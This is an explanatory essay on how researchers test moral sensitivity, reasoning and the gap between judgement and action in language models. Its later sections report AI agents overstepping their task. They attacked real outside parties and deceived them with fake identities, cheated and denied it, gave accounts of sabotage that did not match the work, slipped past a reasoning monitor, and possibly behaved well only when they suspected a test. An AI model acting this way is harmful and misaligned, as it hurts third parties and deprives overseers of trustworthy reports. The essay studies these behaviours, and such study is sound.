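A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. In an experiment described by MINT Lab, Aksoy (2024) gave models the MFQ-2 in eight languages. Scores on all six foundations differed by language and by model, and the effect of language varied between models. Care, loyalty and purity scores were higher in the languages of Western, industrialised countries. In another comparison, models trained mostly on English text favoured personal autonomy, while models trained mostly on Chinese text favoured family and social harmony.

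Sometimes the problem is that a model is bad at the language. On the Defining Issues Test, which scores moral reasoning according to Kohlberg's stages, GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 did no better than chance in Hindi. A low score in Hindi doesn't show whose values the model has picked up. However, a study of trolley problems in 107 languages found no strong evidence that models treated some languages worse than others.

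Even a clear difference in a model's answers between languages could be good or bad. Average authority scores among real people differ widely between Nigeria and Japan, so a model that gave the same answers everywhere would misrepresent people in at least one of those countries. Researchers have to compare the model's answers in a language with those of the people who speak it to find out whether they match. Language is also a poor guide to culture. The man who wants a haircut four days after his father's death may well write to his assistant in English, and so may his secular friend in Dublin.

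### What a questionnaire score can and can't show

A questionnaire score shows how a model answers certain questions under a certain prompt, which makes it useful for comparisons. If two models get the same prompt and one rates disloyalty as far less serious, they differ in some way worth investigating. Yu and colleagues used the MFQ-2 this way in their steering experiments, to see whether a change inside a model changed its answers.

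A model's answers to moral tests are much weaker evidence about what it values. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly surveyed open models that had political personas and found that their answers varied a lot between repetitions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, likewise concludes that moral test results don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues found more stability when they put random passages from books before the questions, particularly for PaLM. But unlike a persona, a random passage doesn't give the model an identity to adopt.

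The scales may also measure something different in models than in people. Psychologists expect care ratings to go with fairness ratings, but across the models in Kirgis's study, they tracked sanctity and authority ratings more closely, perhaps because every company trains its models to avoid anything toxic. A high care score could partly reflect a general readiness to condemn unpleasant behaviour. The questionnaire has also been public since 2008, so a model's pretraining data may include the items and many people's answers.

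Nor do any of these scores establish how a model acts.

### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

A questionnaire can't test moral sensitivity, the first of Rest's four components, because each item names the relevant feature. Kilov and colleagues designed *Discerning What Matters* to test sensitivity along with four other abilities. Participants read a short case and had to:

1. list up to five morally relevant features;
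2. divide 100 points among them according to importance;
3. give a reason why each one matters;
4. reach a conclusion about what to do;
5. identify further information that might change the answer.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published datasets. In one, which the text describes as a moral dilemma, a police officer would have to cover up murals with artistic value to remove ugly graffiti. Six models and 22 members of the public gave answers, and the researchers kept the best public answer to each case for comparison. Another 590 people then read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each ability.

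From these choices the team estimated a score for each model, with the human answers fixed at 0. The score converts into a chance of winning a comparison:

chance of beating the human answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so judges would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five abilities.

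For the second experiment, the researchers chose 12 cases from an unpublished collection so that the cases couldn't have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded words, and the finished versions mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. One describes possible child neglect without using the word "neglect". Ethan inspects a family's home for a cat rescue on a warm day, while a train passes and dogs bark. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and they try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

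This time professional philosophers also answered, and 586 new judges compared the answers. The table shows the chance, calculated from the published scores, that each model's answer beats the public's at identifying relevant features.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
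| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features. None of the models differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini was better than people at saying what else it would need to know.

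Kilov and colleagues attribute the drop to how people write ordinary test cases. Writers leave out irrelevant details, present the case as a dilemma, and use words such as "steal" and "lie" that already imply a moral judgment. Readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so the remaining details look important. A model can then do well by repeating most of what it has read. But in Ethan's case, it has to work out that thin children matter more than barking dogs, and that a cat inspection has turned up a possible child protection problem.

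That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from others. The new cases were unfamiliar as well as unmarked, so part of the earlier success could have come from memory. GPT-4o, which rewrote the cases, was among the models that didn't fall behind people, and it might have had an advantage with its own wording. The differences were also modest, since even Claude's list would win about two comparisons in five.

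Contrary to the team's prediction, philosophers did no better than the public on any ability. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday cases like these, or the members of the public who did all the judging may not recognise a better analysis when they read one. If they don't, they could have misjudged the models too.

### A larger test with newer models

Four of the same researchers later reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces MORPH-1K, a test that needs neither human judges nor another model as judge. Using a model as judge assumes that it already has the moral sensitivity being tested. MORPH-1K checks whether a model lists the same moral features of a case when irrelevant material surrounds it.

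They built it in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the extended dictionary's word scores into 52 themes, such as protection and rescue (care) or broken trust (betrayal).
2. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short stories around these themes, set in personal life, work, society at large or relations with outsiders. The final test has 1,000 of them and covers 50 combinations of virtues and vices, 40 of which pair two different foundations.
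3. The team added noise. Some stories gained irrelevant details, others followed an unrelated anecdote about a drunk at a station or a picnic, and others followed an old conversation between a user and a chatbot.
4. Eight models listed all the morally relevant features they could find in the clean and noisy versions.

The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B, the newest of which came out in April 2026.

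To compare two lists of features, a separate program turns each feature into a vector and measures the cosine between pairs of vectors, which is higher when the meanings are closer. Each feature gets the score of its best match in the other list. The team averages these scores separately for each list, because the two averages can differ. Suppose the clean list contains "duty to her father" and "unfair burden on the women", and their best matches in the noisy list score 0.9 and 0.8. The clean list's average is 0.85. If the noisy list also contains "she works as a nurse", whose best match in the clean list scores only 0.4, the noisy list's average is 0.70.

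Average similarity for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. A model's lists for two unrelated stories scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about that level under some kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least gross failures. However, noise significantly changed the number of features listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models were dividing the same content into features differently, but they can't rule out that some of the changes were moral.

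They acknowledge that a model could also be perfectly stable and completely insensitive. If it answered every story with "wellbeing, duties, fairness and consequences", noise would never change its list, and the similarity would be 1. Its lists for unrelated stories would be identical too, so comparing the similarity under noise with the similarity between stories would reveal the problem. A slightly less generic answer would be harder to detect. In one story, Anika Patel wants to use a paid agency instead of a family ritual for sharing out the care of elderly relatives. A model that only listed the story's topics, such as family tradition and elderly care, would give different lists for different stories and the same list under noise, so the two figures would not distinguish it from a sensitive model.

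An average can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features for the clean hospice case, and nine of them have matches in the noisy list that score 0.86. The tenth, the man's pain, is missing from the noisy list, and its nearest match there scores 0.6. The average is still 0.83, well within the range that the eight models achieved.

### Why the two tests disagree

The results can't establish whether the newer models are better, because those models worked with reasoning set to high effort and the two tests differ in many other ways.

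*Discerning What Matters* stripped moral language out of its cases, but MORPH-1K selected for it. The team rejected stories that scored too low on the dictionary of moral words and preferred those that scored highest. Anika's story ends with the question of whether respecting family structures is an obligation or whether loyalty can mean changing inherited roles. That question names two foundations, and the added details about a ticking clock don't hide them.

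The earlier test also limited participants to five features, so a trivial feature took the place of an important one. MORPH-1K asked for every feature, so a model loses little by including a few irrelevant ones.

Most importantly, the earlier test compared models with people, while MORPH-1K compares each model with itself. MORPH-1K shows that distraction doesn't degrade a model's list, but it relies on earlier research, much of it on older models, for the claim that the list was good to begin with. A direct test would give the 2026 models cases like Ethan's, compare their answers with people's, and use judges who can tell a good analysis from a poor one.

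Both tests also include a prompt to look for morally relevant features, but the hospice's scheduler gets no such prompt when it processes its inbox.

### Scoring the reasoning

After noticing the relevant facts, a model has to reason about them. MINT Lab describes MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues built in 2025 to score a model's reasoning instead of its verdict, since a dilemma can have several defensible answers. It has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, or about 23 per scenario.

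Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. For example, a model might answer the hospice case with "The patient's comfort matters, and so do the hospice's rules, so contact a qualified professional." That answer harms nobody, but it doesn't explain whether the rule serves any purpose tonight or what would follow if no professional answered. Larger models weren't reliably better, and neither were models that did well in science and mathematics. Models did better when reasoning within theories based on consequences or duties than within alternatives such as contractualism.

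MINT Lab concludes that models have learned to produce inoffensive answers without the reasoning that should support them. This goes a little too far, because a model may be capable of a reasoning step that its answer leaves out. Models covered most of the philosophers' points in Zhu and Lazar's later work, which suggests that they can often identify what belongs in an answer. They may leave it out when answering a user.

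The reasons a model writes can also depend on whether it gives them before or after it chooses. Samway and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained their choice afterwards. So if the hospice asked its scheduler why it had left a patient waiting, the scheduler's answer might differ from its reasoning before the decision.

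### Small changes of wording

A moral preference should not depend on how the options are labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this on the Moral Machine, a game about whom a driverless car should spare. Takemoto had earlier given several models these scenarios and reported preferences much like people's, such as saving humans over pets.

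Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got nearly the same results. Then they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer, and most of its apparent preferences reversed.

The original preferences came largely from the way Takemoto's program arranged the options. The choice that saved more people was Case 1 three times as often as it was Case 2, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving more lives. The choice that saved pets was also usually Case 1, so the same model would seem to prefer saving pets over humans.

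Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and repeated the test with more models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The larger models had clearer preferences, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported. They also tested the open models on 16 versions of the prompt with trivial changes, such as a different separator or a question mark. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.6% of scenarios, and the smaller models almost never did.

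That standard is severe, because if each of 15 changes independently altered 10% of answers, only about a fifth of scenarios would keep the same answer throughout. Many of the scenarios are also close calls that set age, sex, fitness and numbers against one another, so a small change can alter the answer. When the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them, the models were highly accurate whatever the wording. Llama 3.1 70B was also fairly steady about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. Answers were least stable where the moral reasons were most evenly balanced or most dubious, which is less alarming than if they had been unstable everywhere.

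This weakness is still a problem for anyone inferring a model's values from such choices. The models tested here are old, but Wasson and colleagues and Libert and colleagues found the same weakness in newer ones. Since the daughter could describe her father's pain in many ways, a hospice should test the scheduler on many such descriptions before trusting it with a real one.

### More than two options

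Real decisions rarely come with two labelled choices. The hospice's scheduler, for example, could ring the deputy manager. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something from both sides, and the other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in somebody the dilemma had left out.

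People and 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 122B, often chose the added options when a test offered more than the original two. A test with only two options can therefore make a model look committed to one value when it would have chosen another option if it had been offered one.

Models chose one of the new options in 41% of dilemmas when a person had written them and in 82% when GPT-5 had. The gap was about as large for other companies' models as for GPT-5. People chose one of the new options in about 60% of dilemmas when a person had written them and in 62% when GPT-5 had. Because the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, the comparison can't prove that authorship caused the difference. But people's choices hardly changed, so the models were probably responding to something about GPT-5's writing that people don't weigh in the same way.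 This is a reason to be cautious about the many benchmarks in which one model grades another's moral reasoning.

Choi and colleagues also had models write their own alternatives. The models' suggestions generally beat people's in comparisons of quality, though the better-structured suggestions tended to be less practical. For example, a suggestion to set up an on-call approval system might read well but not help the man tonight.

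### Advice that people rate highly

People often rate models' moral writing above that of other people. Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without saying which was which. The adults rated GPT-4's better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When asked afterwards to tell the two apart, they did better than chance. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by a professional philosopher. Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful.

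These results show that people find moral advice from GPT-4 and GPT-4o convincing, but not that the advice is better. Models write fluently and at length, and Kilov and colleagues warn that differences in style may have influenced their judges too. Those judges also rated professional philosophers no higher than members of the public, and if lay readers can't recognise expertise in people, their ratings are poor evidence of expertise in a model.

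High ratings matter because people act on advice they trust. A duty manager who reads the scheduler's explanation for leaving a patient until morning may find it thoughtful and leave the settings unchanged.

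## Testing whether moral judgement governs action

If a duty manager asks an AI scheduler whether a patient in severe pain should wait ten hours for a visit, it will probably give a sensible answer. It may still leave the patient waiting when it schedules visits, because it then has to notice the pain without being prompted and act on it while also keeping the rota in order.

### The same case as a question and as a task

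The direct way to check is to give the agent two versions of the same case. In one, a tester describes the situation and asks the agent what it should do. In the other, the tester puts the daughter's message in a simulated inbox, gives the agent its usual tools and records what it does. The tester needs to run each version many times because a model's output varies. If the agent says in 95 of 100 answers that it should get help to the man tonight, but gets help in only 40 of 100 runs, the gap between its stated judgement and its action is 55 percentage points.

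The judgement question has to ask what the agent itself should do, because someone can consistently believe that a nurse should go and that software shouldn't send her. The judgement and action versions also need to include the same facts, or a gap between them may only reflect missing information.

A perfect match between the agent's answer and its action in one case proves little, because an agent that rang the deputy manager about every message, even one about parking, would also get this case right. The tester therefore has to vary the wording, the severity of the pain and the other facts, and compare the agent's answer with its action each time.

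### Choices that change with the wording

Libert and colleagues (September 2026) tested how agents act. Besides the chemical leak, they used two commercial cases. In one, a support agent with instructions to flag customers whose plan doesn't suit them is helping a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. In the other, a customer asks a financial company's agent what happens to their data, and the agent has instructions to prefer a link to the privacy policy over a direct answer. A scripted history leads to one moment when the agent either takes a particular action or doesn't, and both choices are defensible.

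The team wrote each case in five wordings and at five levels of stakes. The leak, for example, ranges from a contained breach to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. In another 1,000 runs per case, they added information that settled the dilemma, such as the manager's permission to intervene. Each of the nine models therefore had 3,500 runs per case and 10,500 in total.

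The first condition is stability under rewording. Suppose that at one level of stakes an agent acts in 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 of its runs on the five wordings, an average of 0.6. The variance measures how far the five rates spread around that average:

variance = (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.085

Rates based on 100 runs would differ a little by chance even if wording had no effect. The expected variance from chance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024, and subtracting it leaves about 0.083. The largest possible variance for five wordings is 0.30, which occurs when an agent always acts on three of them and never on the other two. The score compares the two:

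stability = 1 − √(0.083 / 0.30) ≈ 0.47

A score of 1 would mean that wording made no difference. The published scores average the variance over all five levels of stakes before taking the square root. In this example, chance accounts for less than 3% of the spread, so nearly all of it comes from the wording.

The second condition is that choices move in a consistent direction as the stakes rise. If an agent's rate goes from 0.1 to 0.3, back to 0.2, then to 0.6 and 0.9, the rate has moved by 1.0 in total but ended only 0.8 higher, so the agent scores 0.8 before a correction for chance. An agent that never changes its choice gets the maximum score.

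Decisiveness, the third condition, is lowest when an agent acts half the time. An agent that acts at an average rate of 0.6 scores 1 − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04. The fourth condition covers only the runs with the extra information, where everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it. An agent that always picks that option scores 1, and one that picks it half the time scores 0. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a zero on any condition makes the overall score zero.

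| Model | Chemical leak | Data question | Upgrade | Average | Largest effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 points |

The table shows five of the nine models, including the best and the worst. The last column gives the biggest difference, in percentage points, that wording alone made at a single level of stakes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 99, so the model almost always acted when given one wording and almost never when given another, though the facts were the same. Eight of the nine models had a difference above 50 points at some level of stakes. A good score on one case also did not predict a good score on the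 next, as Gemini's results show.

Changing the stakes had a more consistent effect. Of the 27 combinations of model and case, 22 scored at least 0.9 for consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost very little and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension. The models therefore responded to something morally relevant, though wording could outweigh it.

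Several smaller models got almost perfect overall scores on the leak by doing what the site's engineer asked, however serious the leak was. Their behaviour was consistent, but it doesn't show that they took the harm into account. The overall score can also count one fault twice. An agent that always acts under three wordings of a scenario and never under the other two is completely predictable once the wording is known. But its average rate of acting is 0.6, so it scores 0.04 for decisiveness as well as almost 0 for stability. A low decisiveness score therefore doesn't show that an agent makes opposite choices when given the same prompt.

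### Whether such agents can be aligned

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". Alignment means getting a system to follow a target, whether a set of principles or its owner's intentions. Any such target determines which features of a situation should affect the system's choices. If a trivial change in wording alters those choices, the system isn't following the target.

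It is a neat argument, but it proves less than the conclusion needs.

An agent can make inconsistent choices and still meet its target if the target leaves those choices open. For example, if a company's only rule is that its agent must never lie to customers, the agent can follow that rule perfectly while recommending an upgrade only some of the time. The test cases were dilemmas with two defensible options. Inconsistency does the least harm in such dilemmas, and Oh and Demberg also found the most of it there.

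Some models behave consistently when one option is plainly wrong. Libert and colleagues also ran an older test in which an agent can profit from insider trading, varying details such as names and phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on the version of the test. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never did in 27,000 runs. This could mean that these three models are firmly disposed against insider trading, or that they have learned to recognise a published test.

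The runs where the dilemma had a clear answer are better evidence for the pessimistic view, because any reasonable target would require that answer. On the data question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the option that everybody preferred only about 72% of the time. It sometimes insisted on giving details from internal documents even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. In the upgrade case, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better option about 63% of the time.

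Even so, three scripted cases with two options each are a small basis for a claim about all such agents. Libert and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but argue that a model that is unstable in a controlled setting won't be stable in a less controlled one. That is likely in general, but a forced choice can cause some of the instability. A scheduler that alternates between sending the nurse and waiting might reliably ring the deputy manager if it had that option.

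They also offer two explanations of their data. A model may have an underlying policy that wording distorts, or it may have no policy apart from its reactions to particular wordings. If the first explanation is right, alignment does apply to these agents, and training could reduce how far they fall short of it. The data can't rule that out, so they don't support the strong conclusion. But they do show that a hospice can't learn how its scheduler will act by testing it with a single wording.

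### The July 2026 incident

Libert and colleagues didn't ask their models what the right choice was, so their results can't show whether the models acted against their own judgement. Investigators of a real incident did compare judgement with action.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could hack. Their task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

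In the worst case, Mythos 5 attacked a software project unconnected to the test and tried to deceive its maintainer. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The model had first tried permitted methods, but the instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended route. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

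While it worked, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. If it had sincerely and reasonably believed they were part of the exercise, the incident would have been a factual mistake and would reveal little about its moral judgement.

### Asking the model and watching it

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation in work for AISI. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The team took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. Starting from the same edited summary, they either let Mythos 5 continue the task, with simulated tools so nobody could be harmed, or asked it about the situation.

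After about four additions to the evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run the team observed.

The team then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. This prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, though the attacks in the other 3 are alarming. Mythos 5 responded far more to an order than to the facts that would justify it. A scheduler that behaved this way would help a patient if a manager told it to, but might do nothing if his pain were the only reason to help.

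Six of the seven models, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the evidence of a gap was clear for just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Part of the explanation may be that the models fail to notice the potential harm. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Unlike a direct question about harm, the task doesn't raise the subject. In Rest's terms, a model that answers well and then attacks without considering the victim may have failed at moral sensitivity, before motivation became relevant.

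That explanation is incomplete, because Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about the evidence it did consider. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project included a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. Every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model, including less capable ones. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task. It resembles Haidt's account of people looking for arguments to defend a judgement they have already made, although the evidence about what drives it in a model is indirect.

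Anthropic's experiments suggest that considering possible harm is more likely to prevent an attack than to stop one already under way. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. When Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning, the figure fell to 13%. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself only 2% of the time, and 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesises that a kind of momentum builds up.

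The 13% can be reconciled with AISI's finding that information about the victim made no difference if a consideration has to come up early, and in the model's own reasoning, to affect what it does. AISI added its facts when the model was about to act, whereas Anthropic's edit came earlier and put the moral concern into the model's reasoning. The edit might also have worked more like an instruction than a reason. Either way, it would be worth testing whether a scheduler acts better if it has to list who might suffer before it starts on the rota.

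### Other gaps between words and conduct

Mythos 5 showed the same pattern in an earlier incident, one of four that Anthropic examined in September 2026. Fresh copies of the model that looked at individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the copy carrying out the attack. Anthropic first reported that its models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

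Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in another of those incidents, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its judgement about permission therefore affected its conduct, but it had hardly ever questioned whether it had permission.

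The gap also appears outside hacking. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and rationalised it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. GPT-5 behaved similarly in the dead-dog study, though it was helping a user with acts it condemned rather than committing them itself. Libert and colleagues cite two further 2025 results on how easily conduct shifts. In PropensityBench, models took more dangerous actions when the tools had harmless-sounding names. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, calling an agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed its blackmail rate more than removing the conflict between its goals and its employer's.

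A model's statements after it acts can be as unreliable as its statements beforehand. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that UK AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. In separate tests, UK AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage some work. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match the work it presented 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

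Reading the private reasoning isn't a complete solution either. Anthropic tested software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed Mythos 5's earlier attack because the software also treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

### Newer models and the awareness of being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its reasoning.

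| Model | Reached the last stage | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
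| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but the last column suggests they got it for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its stated reason was usually that the attack would fail, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier or it were more capable. If a model's stated reasons can be trusted, this is the difference between moral performance and moral competence.

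Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, and its September analysis found that adding more of this training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. Both explanations could be partly right.

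GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. The attacks were still outside the scope of its task, even in a simulation.

The results for newer models also vary widely with the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached the last stage in 1% or fewer of AISI's exercises. In Anthropic's simulation of the earlier incident, both took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A low rate on one test is therefore a poor guide to a model's conduct, as is a result from a single wording.

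UK AISI describes testing whether a model will misbehave as a much harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. One successful hack is enough to prove that a model can hack, but a model that behaves well in a thousand runs may do so only because it suspects a test. A hospice can give the scheduler fewer clues that it is in a test by running it on real messages alongside a human coordinator and recording what it would have done, without letting it change the rota. The scheduler might still notice that its changes never take effect. The trial would also have to last long enough to include some nights when a patient is in pain and the manager doesn't answer.

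## Whether moral awareness requires feeling, a body or something at stake

Even if the trial goes well, and for a year the scheduler detects when patients are in pain, however their families describe it, and reliably finds someone with the authority to send help, many people would hesitate to call it morally aware. Moral foundations theory treats care as an evolved emotional response that includes compassion at the sight of suffering. The scheduler learned about compassion from text, which is no reason to think it feels compassion.

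Whether an AI system needs feelings to be morally aware depends on what feelings contribute to moral judgement and whether anything else could replace them. Some researchers think moral awareness requires a body, or a life that can go badly, while others think a system can be morally aware without feelings, a body or anything at stake.

### Feeling and the evidence from psychopathy

Sentimentalists, among them David Hume and Adam Smith in the eighteenth century, hold that moral judgement depends on emotion. Their view supports a short argument about machines:

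1. Nobody can make a genuine moral judgement without the right emotional responses.
2. A language model has no emotional responses.
3. So a language model makes no moral judgements and can only report other people's.

Much of the evidence for the first premise shows only that emotions influence judgement. For example, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) cites experiments in which people who felt disgust condemned acts more harshly. The responses of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in emotion, are better evidence. Like other people, these patients find it more acceptable to divert the runaway trolley than to push the man off the footbridge, but they are more willing than others to push him. Emotion therefore seems to affect judgement in that kind of case, but it doesn't follow that someone without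 emotions couldn't make moral judgements at all.

Both sides also cite research on psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include a lack of empathy, guilt and remorse. If the first premise is true, people with strong psychopathic traits should be bad at telling right from wrong.

By the age of three, children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but deny that the teacher's permission would make hitting fine. The psychologist James Blair tried this kind of task on a small sample of people with psychopathy, who failed to separate the two kinds of rule, as the philosopher Neil Levy describes in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014). One explanation is that somebody unmoved by a victim's pain can't see why hitting is wrong even when the teacher allows it. But Blair's participants tended to call every transgression wrong,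 even with permission, and someone trying to convince an examiner of their good character might answer the same way. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to prevent such answers in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) by giving 109 prisoners a forced choice. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, although some components of psychopathy did.

Cima and colleagues compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 people without convictions. In a stress test, the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders, who therefore seem to have had weak emotional responses. The three groups' answers to 21 dilemmas didn't differ significantly, and all three approved more often of harming someone at a distance than with their own hands. The team concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong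 but don't care.

Fourteen people are too few to rule out a difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas where hands-on harm to one person would benefit others, the psychopathic offenders approved of the harm more often, by 20% to 40%. The team also asked "Would you do it?", which people can answer without considering whether it would be wrong. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, psychopathic traits affected what the students said they would do but not what they judged acceptable.

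*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at only 0.14 with unusual moral judgement, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's judgements. Even that may be too high, since the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. The analysis also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as unusual, although utilitarians often think it is correct. Total psychopathy scores can also hide effects that cancel out. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, different components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions.

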